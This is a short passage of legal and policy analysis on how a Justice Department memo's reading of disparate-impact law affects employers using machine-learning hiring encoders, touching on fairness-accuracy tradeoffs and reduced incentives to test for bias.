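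A rejected applicant might argue that the employer should have used a fair encoder as an alternative. On the office's reading, the alternative must work just as well for the employer. When base rates differ, parity usually reduces accuracy on the recorded labels, so the employer could often reply that the fair encoder works less well. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion also makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing hiring tools for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing will not know how large a parity gap its encoder leaves.
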